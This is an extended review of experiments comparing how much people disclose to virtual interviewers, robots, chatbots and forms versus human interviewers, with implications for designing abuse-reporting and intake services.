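A service that takes names should run its own comparison before it relies on published figures. It could randomly assign days to two modes, as Simms and colleagues did, and keep the questions and the follow-up after a yes the same in both. This would show whether people still disclose more on its form when they know that someone will contact them, which the large anonymous surveys cannot measure.

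## Giving the machine a voice, a face or a body

Researchers have built virtual interviewers and robots that can do some things a form cannot, such as nodding, asking a follow-up question or noticing that someone has misunderstood. They hope to combine an interviewer's warmth with a form's privacy. The risk is that people will hold back from a machine with a face as they would from a person. *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode* describes an early experiment by Sproull and colleagues in which people who used a human-like interface presented themselves more favourably than people who used a text one, though other researchers found little sign of this in social surveys.

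### Who people think is listening

The best-known evidence for virtual interviewers comes from a 2014 experiment at the University of Southern California by Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch, Aisha King and Louis-Philippe Morency. They recruited 239 adults through Craigslist. Each participant talked aloud to the same animated woman on a screen, with nobody else in the room. She began with easy questions, such as where the person was from, then asked about symptoms such as poor sleep, and finished with pleasant questions, such as what the person was most proud of. She nodded, asked follow-up questions and sometimes said she was sorry to hear something.

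The researchers independently varied what participants were told about the figure and how it actually worked. Before the interview, they told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the figure. They told the others that it worked like a puppet, and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and would choose what it said. In each group, the figure was automatic for some participants and operated for others by a hidden person, who picked from the same stock of questions and reactions as the software. So some participants in each group were wrong about whether a person was listening.

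After the interview, participants filled in a questionnaire about how much they had feared the interviewer's judgement. A second questionnaire measured impression management, the effort to look good, by how much they agreed with improbably flattering statements such as "I never regret my decisions". Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* reports that the researchers also analysed video of each participant's face for signs of emotion, and that an observer rated how willing participants were to disclose when answering sensitive questions, such as how close they were to their family.

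People who believed they were talking to a computer feared judgement less, tried less hard to look good, showed more intense sadness and struck the observer as more open. The companion paper by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, *It's Only a Computer*, gives the effect size for fear as 0.75, but its averages (16.5 points against 18.6) and test statistics imply about 0.4. For impression management, they imply about 0.33. Both effects are modest, and the one for impression management only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance.

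Participants' fear and impression management depended on who they believed was running the figure, but not on who actually was. They found the automatic version less usable, probably because it made more mistakes, but the mistakes didn't make them more guarded.

The experiment compared people who believed a computer controlled an animated figure with people who believed a person controlled the same figure. Nobody faced a human interviewer, so it can't show that people tell a virtual interviewer more than they would tell a nurse. The human condition was also uncomfortable, since participants thought a stranger was watching from another room. One participant who had been told that a person controlled the figure complained about the people listening in: "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." An interviewer who sat down and introduced herself might have bothered him less.

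The results also depend on which participants the researchers kept. They dropped 21 sessions in which the hidden operator had learned what the participant believed, then dropped everyone who answered wrongly when asked whether a computer or a human had controlled the figure. That left 154 people, so about 64 must have answered wrongly. Removing people after random assignment means the groups may no longer be alike. If the people who didn't believe that a human controlled the figure were also the least worried about being watched, removing them would make that group look more fearful.

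The experiment suggests that people are less guarded when they think nobody is listening at that moment. In announcing the study, USC went too far by saying that people were more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was observing, because nobody checked their answers against the truth and the sensitive questions were far milder than a question about rape or partner violence. A service that had staff watch live while a virtual interviewer spoke to clients would probably lose this benefit once the clients knew. The experiment doesn't show what happens when people know that someone will read their answers later. Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) came closer to testing this with military service members in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*.

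### The same voice with and without a face

Everyone in the 2014 experiment saw the animated woman, so it couldn't show whether her face made people more open or less. Lind and colleagues (2013), in *Why do survey respondents disclose more when computers ask the questions?*, had already tested the effect of a face with 235 people in a laboratory. Some heard a recorded voice with no face, as in ACASI. Others saw one of two animated interviewers, one with more facial movement than the other, and the rest met a live interviewer. All four modes used the live interviewer's voice, and the animated faces copied her movements.

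Disclosure here meant admitting embarrassing facts about drinking, drugs, sex and other personal behaviour. Lind and colleagues focused on ten questions that the voice-only and live-interview groups had answered differently. On most of these, people disclosed more to the voice alone than in any of the other three modes. Conrad, Schober and colleagues (2015), in *Comprehension and engagement in survey interviews with virtual agents*, add that the animated interviewers differed little if at all from the live one, and that on some questions people disclosed less to the livelier face than to the stiffer one.

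Choosing the questions in this way favours the voice, because a question could be selected partly because the voice-only group happened to be unusually candid. But the results for the animated faces were close to those for the live interviewer, whereas luck alone should have put them about halfway between the voice and the live interviewer. With only about 60 people in each mode, this is suggestive rather than proof. It is more striking because people answered the animated interviewers by clicking or typing, so they never had to say anything embarrassing aloud to a face.

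Pickard and Roster (2020), in *Using computer automated systems to conduct personal interviews*, found much the same with open-ended questions. They randomly assigned 158 students to a recorded voice, an animated interviewer or a human interviewer, then measured disclosure through the students' own reports and trained judges' scores of the answers. The students disclosed more to the voice than to the two kinds of interviewer with a face, taken together. There was no significant difference between the animated interviewer and the human, but a study with about 53 people in each group would often miss a difference smaller than half a standard deviation in either direction.

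A third comparison, the doctoral thesis *Eliciting Information from Adults* (Hsu, 2020), tested a cartoon-like human avatar against a moving sound wave like Siri's. A hidden person operated and voiced both, so participants could not have been reacting to a human operator in one and software in the other. They gave more coherent accounts of an embarrassing event in their own lives to the sound wave, and said they would rather discuss embarrassing subjects with it, especially sex. Overall, though, they said they preferred a face-to-face human professional to an avatar. People can prefer one listener while telling another more, as the women in Tokyo may have done when they reported feeling comfortable with the nurse.

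These three studies suggest that a face reduces disclosure somewhat, but a larger study complicates this. In *Video in Survey Interviews*, Conrad, Schober and colleagues (2023) asked 1,067 people the same 36 questions. Some spoke to an interviewer over live video, some watched recordings of the same interviewers reading the questions, and some read the questions in an ordinary web survey. Disclosure meant giving socially undesirable answers, such as admitting to visiting pornography sites or not voting. People were least candid over live video, but they were more candid with the recorded interviewers, whose faces they could see, than with plain text. An earlier study they cite, by Haan and colleagues, found about equal disclosure with recorded video and text.

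A theory by the psychologist Blascovich may reconcile these results. It holds that people respond socially to a figure on a screen if they believe a person is behind it or if it behaves enough like a person. *Advantages of Virtual Agents over Clinical Psychologists during Comprehensive Mental Health Interviews* (Yokotani, Takagi and Wakashima, 2018) set out to test this theory. The 2014 experiment varied whether people believed a person was behind the figure, while Lind and colleagues varied how the figure behaved. A recorded interviewer looks completely human but obviously can't see or hear anyone, so people may not feel observed. An animated figure may seem more likely to react.

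The studies also had different baselines, so that explanation is uncertain. Lind and colleagues compared a face with a voice, whereas the video study compared a face and a voice together with text. Perhaps hearing a question read aloud makes people more candid, and adding a face removes only part of that gain. To settle this, an experiment would need to compare text, voice alone, a recorded face and an animated face.

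### Saying more without admitting more

*Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech* (Laban, George and colleagues, 2020) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that people disclose more to humans than to machines. In three experiments at the University of Glasgow, each participant talked to the male experimenter, a small humanoid robot called Nao and a smart speaker used as a voice assistant. The experimenter triggered the machines' scripted questions from outside the room, but he told participants that the machines worked by themselves and that he would not actively listen to those conversations.

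Disclosure meant two things in these experiments: how many words people spoke, and how much they felt they had revealed. The average length of an answer, in words, was as follows:

| | Participants | To the human | To the robot | To the voice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 26 | 132 | 97 | 90 |
| Second experiment | 27 | 89 | 46 | 47 |
| Third experiment | 61 | 127 | 86 | 85 |

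The differences in the first experiment could be due to chance, but in the other two, the differences between the human and each machine were too large for that. In all three experiments, people felt that they had revealed more to the human than to the voice assistant. The robot's body didn't lead people to give longer answers than they gave the voice assistant, even in the third experiment, when Laban and colleagues programmed the robot to nod while people spoke.

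Word counts are a poor guide to whether someone will admit to a sensitive harm. The questions covered everyday subjects such as money, work, hobbies, relationships and health, which people can discuss for a minute without revealing anything they would rather hide. People may have said more to the human partly out of social habit, because a short answer seems ruder to a person than to a loudspeaker. The share of emotional words was about the same for all three listeners.

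The result still matters for an intake system. A woman who ticks yes to a question about violence has disclosed it, but staff may also need to know what happened, when, and whether the man has a key to her flat. If people give machines answers two thirds as long as those they give humans, as they did in Laban and colleagues' third experiment, a machine that receives more disclosures could still collect less detail about each one.

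Yokotani and colleagues' study is unusual in comparing how much people disclose about symptoms of mental illness to a virtual interviewer and to an experienced clinical psychologist. Fifty-five Japanese students talked to both, in random order. They described more symptoms of depression and anxiety, especially social phobia, to the psychologist, and felt far more rapport with him. Some of this difference came from the questions, because the psychologist asked about the students' whole lives while the virtual interviewer asked mainly about current symptoms.

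The exception was eating disorders, where four students reported worse symptoms to the machine. One woman told it she binged more than twice a week, but told the psychologist she did so once in six months. Another told only the machine that her periods had stopped. Yokotani and colleagues suggest that the students found it easier to discuss their bodies with the machine's female character than with a male psychologist. The difference may therefore have more to do with the interviewer's sex than with the machine, but four people are too few to tell which explanation is right.

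The answers about alcohol showed a different weakness. Three students who had drunk until they blacked out in the past year did not meet the machine's criteria for alcohol abuse, probably because they decided for themselves what counted as a problem and didn't think a blackout was one. They had not hidden anything out of shame, so even complete privacy would not have corrected their answers, though an interviewer who could explain the question might have.

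Conrad and colleagues' 2015 experiment tested this ability, though with harmless questions. Seventy-three people answered 12 questions about housing, jobs and purchases on behalf of fictional characters, so the researchers knew the right answers. People answered more accurately when the virtual interviewer could clarify what a question meant. A hidden person supplied the clarifications, so the experiment did not test whether software of the time could do this. A livelier face made people smile and nod more but did not improve their accuracy, and they rated it as less natural.

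### Robots that ask children about bullying and low mood

Children may fear upsetting an adult or getting into trouble with one, so some researchers hoped they would speak more freely to a robot. The main work on bullying comes from Cindy Bethel's group at Mississippi State University. *Using Robots to Interview Children about Bullying* (Bethel et al., 2016) reports an experiment with 60 children aged 8 to 12, in which a robot interviewed half and a human interviewed the rest. There were few significant differences. Children were more likely to tell the robot that others teased fellow students about their looks, but when many answers are compared, one or two may differ by chance. Only nine of the 60 said they had been bullied in the past month, far too few to compare the two interviewers.

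Children's opinions favoured the robots more clearly than their disclosures did. *User expectations of privacy in robot assisted therapy* (Henkel, Baugus and colleagues, 2019) drew on 142 interviews about bullying with children aged 8 to 17, who were randomly assigned to different robot and human interviewers. Afterwards, the children credited the robots with more of the qualities that would protect them socially, such as privacy and freedom from judgement. According to Mother Jones' *Kids Are Especially Tough to Interview About Abuse. Are Robots the Solution?* (2020), more than half the children in one of Bethel's experiments said they could confide in the robot in a way they couldn't with a human. But saying this is much easier than actually confiding, and what children disclosed in the experiment with 60 children showed little sign of the robot's advantage.

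The human interviewers were also at an unusual disadvantage because they had to read their lines from a teleprompter behind the child. Two hidden researchers chose the lines for both the humans and the robots to keep the interviews comparable. A trained interviewer free to use her own judgement might have done better.

The children's sense of privacy was also partly mistaken. The hidden researchers followed every interview through three cameras and three microphones. That may be acceptable in research on bullying, with safeguards. But an institution that used a robot to ask about abuse would have to tell children, in words they could understand, that adults were listening. The robot's advantage might then disappear if the children had been more open because they thought it would keep a secret.

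In *Can Robots Help in the Evaluation of Mental Wellbeing in Children?* (2022), a Nao robot gave 28 children aged 8 to 13 two standard questionnaires about mood and anxiety, each child in a 45-minute session. The children and their parents had already filled in one of these online. Cosmos' *Confiding in robots* reports that some children told the robot things they had not shared in the standard questionnaires. But no human interviewer asked the same questions in a comparable session, and the robot came second, after the children had had time to think about their answers. The University of Cambridge, where the researchers worked, says that a parent or guardian and members of the team watched from the next room. The study shows that children will answer a robot's questions about their mood, but it does not show that a robot finds distress that a kind adult would miss.

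### Choosing a design

These results don't support adding an animated face to increase disclosure. Text or a recorded voice is a better starting point, and either is cheaper than a robot. If some users need to see a person, for example because they use sign language, recordings of a human signer or speaker are more promising than an animated figure. But the evidence for recorded faces comes from spoken surveys, so a service would need to test signed recordings with signers.

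A designer who gives the system a face must also choose its age, sex and ethnicity. Hsu's participants said they would be most comfortable telling embarrassing things to a female avatar aged about 45 to 54, but someone whose abuser was a woman of that age might prefer no face at all. A voice raises some of the same problems, but a system can let people choose the voice or turn it off.

People should also be able to answer silently. Schober and colleagues' smartphone users disclosed more by text than by voice. Unlike ACASI, a robot or smart speaker also usually requires people to talk, which is a serious drawback for a woman whose partner is in the next room.

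Designers would do better to work on explaining questions and asking sensible follow-ups than on realistic expressions. Besides their own findings on clarification, Conrad and colleagues cite an experiment by von der Pütten and colleagues in which a more talkative virtual interviewer led students to reveal more about love and relationships. The systems in these experiments mostly chose from fixed scripts or relied on hidden operators. Software built on large language models can compose its own explanations and replies, but this may also make the machine seem more like someone who understands and judges.

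The participants were mostly students, paid volunteers and children in university laboratories, and none had come to report an assault. Few had any reason to fear what would happen if they answered honestly, so the experiments provide evidence about the fear of judgement but very little about the fear of consequences.

Most participants also used the machine only once. Gratch and colleagues cite work by Vardoulakis in which patients who repeatedly used a virtual human tried harder over time to look good, while those who used a text system tried less hard. Someone who contacts a service several times before mentioning abuse might therefore grow more guarded with an animated interviewer.

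## Using a chatbot that holds a conversation

A chatbot built on a large language model can reply to whatever a person types. If a woman writes that her partner "gets angry", it can ask what he does when he is angry, whereas a form would move on to the next question. It can also express sympathy and talk about itself as though it had personal experiences. Each of these behaviours makes it more like a human listener, which could encourage people to disclose more or bring back the fear of judgement that a form avoids.

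### What a conversation adds to a form

In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined how well an off-the-shelf model follows up on answers. A bot running on a 2025 OpenAI voice model held spoken interviews with 15 students at a US university, one at a time, about their use of AI. The researchers gave it an outline and told it to ask one question at a time and build on the answers. The bot asked for an example or more detail in only 4.9% of its 428 turns, and in 27.1% it only acknowledged the answer. Despite the instruction, more than a quarter of the turns that contained a question contained at least two, and students often answered only the first. Someone asked "Has he hurt you, and are you safe now?" could likewise answer the first question and leave the more urgent one unanswered.

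Newer models probably follow such instructions better, but Zhang and colleagues doubt that instructions are enough. They suggest that the software check each question before asking it, and that researchers be able to set how persistent the bot is, for example by requiring it to ask for detail at least twice on key topics. An intake system would also need a maximum, because a person who has just disclosed a rape may not want to elaborate.

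Five of the 15 students said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be watching or judging them, although a researcher was on the video call. Others made less effort. One said, "I just didn't feel the need to delve deeper into all my answers." The students' median answer was about as long with the bot (18.4 words) as with the researcher who interviewed them afterwards about the experience (18.6 words). But the two interviews used different questions, so the similar lengths are only weak evidence that students answered both in equal depth.

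Sympathy seems to matter less than understanding and useful help. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), Cao, Laabadli and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who had at some point found a chatbot empathic. Most did not believe that it could share their feelings or care about them. They still told it more sensitive things than they otherwise would have, because it seemed to understand their situation in depth and gave useful help. In the student interviews, too, those who praised the bot's listening pointed to moments when it restated what they had said, while others found its stock phrases repetitive. An accurate paraphrase might therefore work better than a phrase like "I'm so sorry to hear that". But since Cao and colleagues interviewed only people who had found a chatbot empathic, their study can't establish how common this response is.

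People often confide in someone who has confided in them, and some researchers have tried to reproduce this by having chatbots talk about their own feelings. Cao and colleagues cite work by Lee and others in which people disclosed more to a chatbot that did so. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* describes the wider findings as mixed, because in other studies even deeply personal disclosures from a chatbot created no intimacy. Using this technique for reporting also raises a moral objection, because a chatbot that claims to know how frightening an assault is has made that up, and an invented experience should not sway someone deciding whether to report an assault.

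A chatbot can also remember earlier conversations. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people over repeated chats and found that they shared more opinions and personal experiences with a model that had memory than with the control version. Memory could help someone who approaches a painful subject over several weeks, but this is not clear, because it did not lead people to share more feelings. Overall, they shared feelings far less often than opinions.

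### The same replies under a different label

In 2018, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner ran one of the earliest experiments on confiding in chatbots, with 98 participants according to *Replika in the Metaverse*. As Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, the researchers randomly told participants that their online chat partner was a person or a chatbot, and asked them to discuss either their feelings about a problem or their schedule for the day. A person always wrote the replies, because chatbots of the time could not respond well enough.

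People disclosed as much when they believed they were talking to a chatbot as when they believed they were talking to a human. Under both beliefs, talking about feelings left them feeling better and more understood than talking about their schedule, and by the same amount. With fewer than 100 people, the experiment could have missed a small difference. Ho also cautioned that the result assumed a chatbot able to reply as well as a human, which did not yet exist. That caution applies much less now, since Cao and colleagues cite several studies in which people rated AI replies as more empathic than human ones.

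In a 2025 experiment by Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues, 22 adults talked to two chatbots that followed the same script, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant (Dolan, 2025, *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*). The questions covered everyday matters such as work, health and social life. People wrote longer answers to Sam, felt they had disclosed more and found the conversation more comforting.

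Most participants suspected that both were chatbots, so believing that Sam was human can't fully explain the difference. Laban thinks that a human name and introduction are enough to trigger social habits. The participants may also have done what they thought the researchers expected, which is a greater risk when each person sees both versions. And although they wrote more to Sam, their answers to the chatbot expressed stronger emotions, both positive and negative, so it would be too simple to say that they were more open with him.

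*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the label experiments, with 492 students in Germany, none of them in treatment for a mental health problem. Each exchanged written answers with a partner who seemed to be replying live but whose answers had been prepared beforehand. Students in a laboratory had written some of these answers, and PaLM 2, an older Google language model, had generated the rest in the character of six invented students. Some participants discussed light subjects and others emotional ones, such as their most treasured memory.

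When participants believed their partner was human and the topics were emotional, they felt closer to the AI's characters than to the real students, averaging 4.48 compared with 3.85 on a nine-point scale (an effect size of about 0.36). The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, about 38 per hundred compared with 32 in the students' answers. Participants also used slightly more of these words when they read the AI's answers (34.8 per hundred compared with 33.3), a difference that was only just statistically significant.

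The real students may have had more reason to be reserved, because they wrote their answers in a room with nine others and knew that one of those people would read them. The invented students had nobody to face afterwards, so part of the AI's advantage may come from the human writers' fear of judgement.

Kleinert and colleagues then told other participants that the partner was an AI, using the same two sets of answers and only the emotional subjects. Average closeness fell from 4.17 to 3.72, and participants' own answers were 8% shorter, at 182 words instead of 198. Words about the self, emotions and other people still made up about 34% of what participants wrote, so by this measure their answers were no less personal.

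The paper's title includes the words "but only when labelled as human", which claims more than the evidence supports. The reported averages imply that, under the AI label, the AI's answers and the students' answers both scored about 3.7 for closeness. But the test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage was not statistically significant, so the advantage may have shrunk rather than disappeared.

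On these figures, an organisation that gave its chatbot a human name and let people assume it was a person would get answers about 9% longer. But anyone who discovered the truth after describing an assault would have good reason to distrust everything else the service had told them. Laban also says that his experiment is not an argument for deceiving users.

### When people weigh a person against a chatbot

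In the label experiments, participants could not choose their partner and needed nothing from that partner. Someone with a real problem may care more about whether the listener can help.

*Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026) asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation. Everyone read the same conversation, which ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" One group imagined having it face to face with a doctor, another saw it as a text chat with "Dr. Johnny Doe", and a third saw it as a text chat with "MindGuideBot". All three groups then rated how willing they would be to disclose private mental health information.

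Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 for the doctor in person, 4.23 for the doctor by text and 3.85 for the chatbot. The difference between the doctor in person and the chatbot was fairly large (effect size 0.59), but the difference between the doctor by text and the chatbot could be due to chance. The abstract's claim that people were less willing to disclose to chatbots than to humans is therefore clearly supported only for humans in the same room.

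Even the comparison between the two text chats is doubtful, because people who saw the chat with Dr. Doe largely thought they were dealing with a machine. They rated their agreement with a statement to that effect at 5.12 out of 7, not far below the 5.92 in the chatbot group. The experiment therefore compares an imagined in-person meeting with two text chats that both seemed automated, and it can't separate the effect of talking to a human from the effect of meeting in person.

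Embarrassment can reverse the preference for humans. Vereckey, in *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing*, describes three experiments by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang. In one, 965 people imagined having a problem such as a large credit card debt. For some, the cause was beyond their control, such as unavoidable medical bills, and for others it was embarrassing, such as frivolous spending. Most people wanted to explain the problem to a human adviser, except when the cause was embarrassing.

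Another experiment, with 744 people, varied how embarrassing the scenario was and how competent the advisers were. People were more drawn to the AI when it was described as highly skilled and when the scenario was more embarrassing, such as being caught overstating one's qualifications. Sussman and Yang conclude that people weigh an adviser's competence against the discomfort of being judged, and choose the human only if they expect the better advice to be worth the shame. The two considerations together predicted people's choices better than either did alone.

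The third experiment came closer to real disclosure. People described an embarrassing financial or technical problem of their own to a human or an AI adviser, and earned more if they revealed more. Two independent reviewers scored how directly people admitted the cause, how much detail they gave and whether they tried to justify themselves. People justified themselves to the human 33% of the time and to the AI 15% of the time.

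That difference fits the 2014 experiment with an animated interviewer, in which people who believed they were talking to a computer tried less hard to look good. The difference does not show that people admitted more, because a person can leave out both the excuse and the embarrassing fact. Justifications can also be useful to an intake system. A woman who explains that she went back to her partner's flat to collect her son may be defending herself against blame, but she has also told the service that there is a child there.

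The trade-off may work differently for abuse. The embarrassing debts were the participants' own fault, whereas a person who has been assaulted may feel ashamed without having done anything wrong. Competence also means something different when she wants protection rather than advice, since no chatbot can go to court with her or find her a bed for the night. Zaino, in *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, quotes the paper's conclusion that the use of AI in professional services will depend partly on "how domains differ in the social costs of disclosure". The practical and legal consequences of disclosing abuse may be greater than the social ones, and the experiments did not vary them.

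Pooling the research has not settled the question either. *Self-Disclosure and AI Conversational Agents in Healthcare Contexts* (2025) is a review and meta-analysis of 21 quantitative studies. According to its abstract, it identifies the main factors that contribute to disclosure to AI, but the abstract gives no overall effect and no comparison with human listeners. The review therefore can't be used as evidence that people tell chatbots more, or less, than they tell staff.

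### Why belief in a machine helps in some experiments and not in others

In the 2014 experiment, believing that a computer was in control made people more open. In the later ones, it often made no difference or made them say less. The experiments differed in subject and in what they measured:

| Experiment | Subject | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animated interviewer, 2014 | Symptoms and personal questions | Fear of judgement, observer's rating of openness | Computer label helped |
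| Hidden human, 2018 | A personal problem or the day's schedule | Disclosure in the chat | No difference |
| Sam and Chatbot D12, 2025 | Work, health, social life | Length of answers, feeling of having disclosed | Human label helped |
| Prepared answers, 2026 | Memories, friendship | Length of answers | Human label helped |
| Prepared answers, 2026 | Memories, friendship | Proportion of personal words | No difference |
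| Imagined consultation, 2026 | Seeing or hearing things | Stated willingness | Doctor in person ahead of chatbot |
| Choice of adviser | Debt and other problems | Preferred adviser | AI preferred if embarrassing |

One possible explanation is that a machine helps with shameful subjects but not with merely personal ones. The adviser experiments support this most directly, because they changed only how embarrassing the same problem was. It also fits the results for Sam and for the prepared answers, where people had little to be ashamed of and wrote more under the human label.

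The imagined consultation is evidence against this explanation, since few questions carry more stigma than one about hearing voices. But admitting to hearing voices can also lead to a diagnosis or to hospital, so people may have considered those consequences as well as shame. Some may also have wanted a doctor who could treat them.

*LLMs for health* (Beets, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) also challenges the idea that machines have a special advantage for shameful subjects. In its experiment, a representative Dutch sample of 1,388 people each imagined using a chatbot for two conditions, one less sensitive, such as anaemia, and one more sensitive, such as an eating disorder. They were no more willing to share personal information about the more sensitive condition, and were slightly less inclined to use the chatbot for it (2.75 compared with 2.83 on a five-point scale).

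This result undermines the idea that people disclose more readily to machines less than it seems to. The study offered no human alternative, and people may have been even less willing to discuss the sensitive condition with a person. In the example scenarios, the imagined patient had also already made the difficult disclosure to a doctor or psychologist, and wanted the chatbot to answer remaining questions or summarise a letter.

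Another possible explanation is that people do not act as they predict they will, though this can't account for the whole pattern. A participant asked to imagine confiding in a chatbot may think of data leaks and bad advice, then forget about both once they are talking to one. But people's stated preferences were themselves mixed, favouring the doctor in one set of experiments and the AI adviser in another. Their behaviour was also mixed, with no difference in 2018 and longer answers to Sam in 2025.

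It is more useful to separate how much people say from what they are willing to admit. In both experiments that found an advantage for the human label, people wrote more under that label. Measures closer to candour did not follow the same pattern. The proportion of personal words did not change with the label, people wrote more emotionally to Chatbot D12 than to Sam, and they made fewer excuses to the AI adviser. These measures are rough, and none of them is an admission of something like abuse, but the results suggest that people make more effort for a person and are less guarded with a machine. Zhang and colleagues similarly propose that removing the human listener makes it easier to raise a subject but weakens the sense of obligation to explain it.

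The remaining explanation is that a human label should matter more when a conversation depends on rapport, because people may see little point in getting to know a machine. People can answer a single question about drug use without any relationship, but the exercise with prepared answers was designed to make strangers feel close by having them take turns confiding. Laban has noted that the human advantage in his earlier work appeared when people first met the machine, which leaves open whether it would fade. *Replika in the Metaverse* cites a study of 18 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, whose conversations became more emotional as their trust grew. But people who dislike such a chatbot stop using it, so a study of those who stay will tend to find growing trust. To test the rapport explanation, researchers would have to vary the label over several conversations, but each label experiment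 covered only a short online exchange.

Shame and effort together explain the results best, though neither explanation has been tested on people reporting a crime. If both are right, an intake system could let someone first disclose the harm to a chatbot or a form, then offer to connect them with a person for the full account. Staff should not assume that the transcript of a first conversation with the software contains everything someone would have told a patient human.

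### What people tell chatbots without being asked

Many people now confide in general-purpose chatbots that were not designed to take reports. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a student described typing long messages to ChatGPT when overwhelmed, including fears that would be hard to share even with a close friend. Another student said that friends and relatives told chatbots things they probably would not say aloud. These accounts are evidence that such disclosure happens, but they come from two students in a study about privacy and don't establish how common it is.

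Companies that run chatbots can count conversations that mention suicide or abuse, and for a service with hundreds of millions of users the count will be large even if such conversations are rare. If one in a thousand of a service's 500 million weekly users mentioned suicidal thoughts each week, that would be half a million people. A count that large would give the company a strong reason to make its chatbot's replies safe, but it would not show that people prefer telling a chatbot to telling a human.

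To show a preference, the company would need to know what the same people told others. If 1,000 people with suicidal thoughts all use a chatbot, and 300 tell the chatbot while 500 tell a friend or doctor, the company sees only the 300 disclosures. Some of the 300 may also be among the 500. Beets and colleagues cite a study by McBain and others in which people who had already discussed their mental health with a physician were more likely to use a chatbot for it. For those people, the chatbot added to human help.

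Another reason is that a chatbot is available at any hour, costs little or nothing and has no waiting list. Someone who confides in one at three in the morning may have preferred a person but had no one to call. Others may have started with a question about homework or a legal form and mentioned the abuse in passing, without deliberately choosing a chatbot to confide in.

The count would also be uncertain. Software that searches for mentions of suicide may pick up a novelist's plot or a worried parent's question, and it may miss a person who writes only that everyone would be better off without her. One person may have ten such conversations in a week. A survey could ask people whom they told, whom they told first and whom they would have preferred to tell, but its results would depend on the willingness to disclose that it was trying to measure.

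These users also have not made a report. A person who tells ChatGPT about a violent partner may be looking for comfort or trying to work out whether what happened counts as abuse. She may confide because she assumes nobody will act. If a police force or an employer offered the same software as a way to report, she might say much less.

### The trial that would settle the question

A search of PubMed, a database of medical research, found no randomised trials published since 2025 that compared a language model with trained staff in taking real reports of abuse. The search could have missed such a trial, for example one published in a computing or criminology journal. The experiments described above don't show what happens with real reports either, because their participants were students, paid volunteers and members of survey panels, and many only imagined having the problem.

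A trial would have to count everyone offered each route, including those who left at once. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues, 2025), an AI interviewer called 104 members of a US survey panel, none of whom had opted out of automated surveys, and told those who answered that they were speaking with an AI. Of the 70 people who picked up, 29 hung up during the introduction. Most of those who took part and later answered a follow-up survey said they were at least as comfortable as with a human interviewer, but that result excludes the people who hung up.

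If 41% of people left an AI intake system in the same way and nobody left a human one, those who stayed would have to disclose about 1.7 times as often for the AI system to receive as many disclosures. That is a bigger difference than the one between the computer and providers in the clinic with 250 pregnant women, or between the paper form and the nurse in Tokyo. The ratio needed in practice would probably be lower, since people also hang up on human callers, and someone who seeks out a service has more reason to stay than someone who answers a survey call. A service can easily measure its own dropout rate by recording how many people leave when they learn that they are talking to software.

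The trial should also use trained staff who have enough time, because a comparison with a hurried receptionist would favor the chatbot. Both groups would need the same information about who will read the report, the same follow-up and an easy way to reach a person at any point. Researchers could then compare how many people disclosed harm, how much of the information staff needed was in their accounts, and how many were still in contact with the service a month later.

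## Telling people who will read the report and what may follow

People seem to be more candid with machines partly because they feel nobody is listening, as the 2014 experiment with an animated interviewer suggested. But a report of violence is useful only if somebody eventually reads and acts on it. An honest service has to explain this before asking the first question, and it may then lose some of the extra disclosures it hoped to gain by using a machine.

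The loss should be small for people who mainly fear the listener's reaction and large for people who mainly fear what a later reader might do.

### Service members with a career to protect

When US service members return from a deployment, they fill in a health form that becomes part of their military record. Many worry that they could lose a posting or a security clearance if they admit to psychological symptoms. Lucas and colleagues compared this official form with an anonymous copy on a computer and with a virtual interviewer much like the one in the 2014 experiment.

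Their first study used all three methods with 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just spent a year in Afghanistan, though technical failures left only 24 to analyse. The second study, with 126 current and former service members, left out the official form. Each method covered the same three symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD): unwanted memories or nightmares, avoidance of reminders, and being easily startled. The average number of symptoms people reported, out of three, was as follows:

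| | Official form | Anonymous form | Virtual interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study (24 people) | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Second study (126 people) | Not used | 1.05 | 1.21 |
| Second study, milder symptoms (64 people) | Not used | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Second study, more severe symptoms (62 people) | Not used | 1.95 | 1.92 |

In the first study, the 24 people reported 6 symptoms in total on the official form, 8 on the anonymous form and 19 to the virtual interviewer. Anonymity added 2 symptoms and the interviewer another 11, so the career consequences appear to have hardly mattered. Lucas and colleagues attribute the additional 11 to the interviewer's ability to build rapport, since the anonymous form gave the same protection.

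Much of the interviewer's lead probably came from the wording. The forms asked about an experience so upsetting that in the past month the person had been "constantly on guard, watchful, or easily startled". The interviewer asked people to describe any recent times they had felt jumpy or easily startled, which is easier to say yes to. When the second study used the same wording for both methods, the interviewer's lead shrank from 0.46 of a symptom to 0.16, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The interview also always came after the anonymous form, which gave people time to think about the questions.

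The virtual interviewer's lead in the second study came entirely from people who had scored low on a longer PTSD questionnaire. Lucas and colleagues suggest that a virtual interviewer could find people whom questionnaires miss. Part of the lead may be a statistical effect, because people picked for their low answers on one written form tend to give low answers on another and score a little higher on anything else. The same effect should have lowered the interviewer's figure among the high scorers, but it barely did, so it is probably not the whole explanation.

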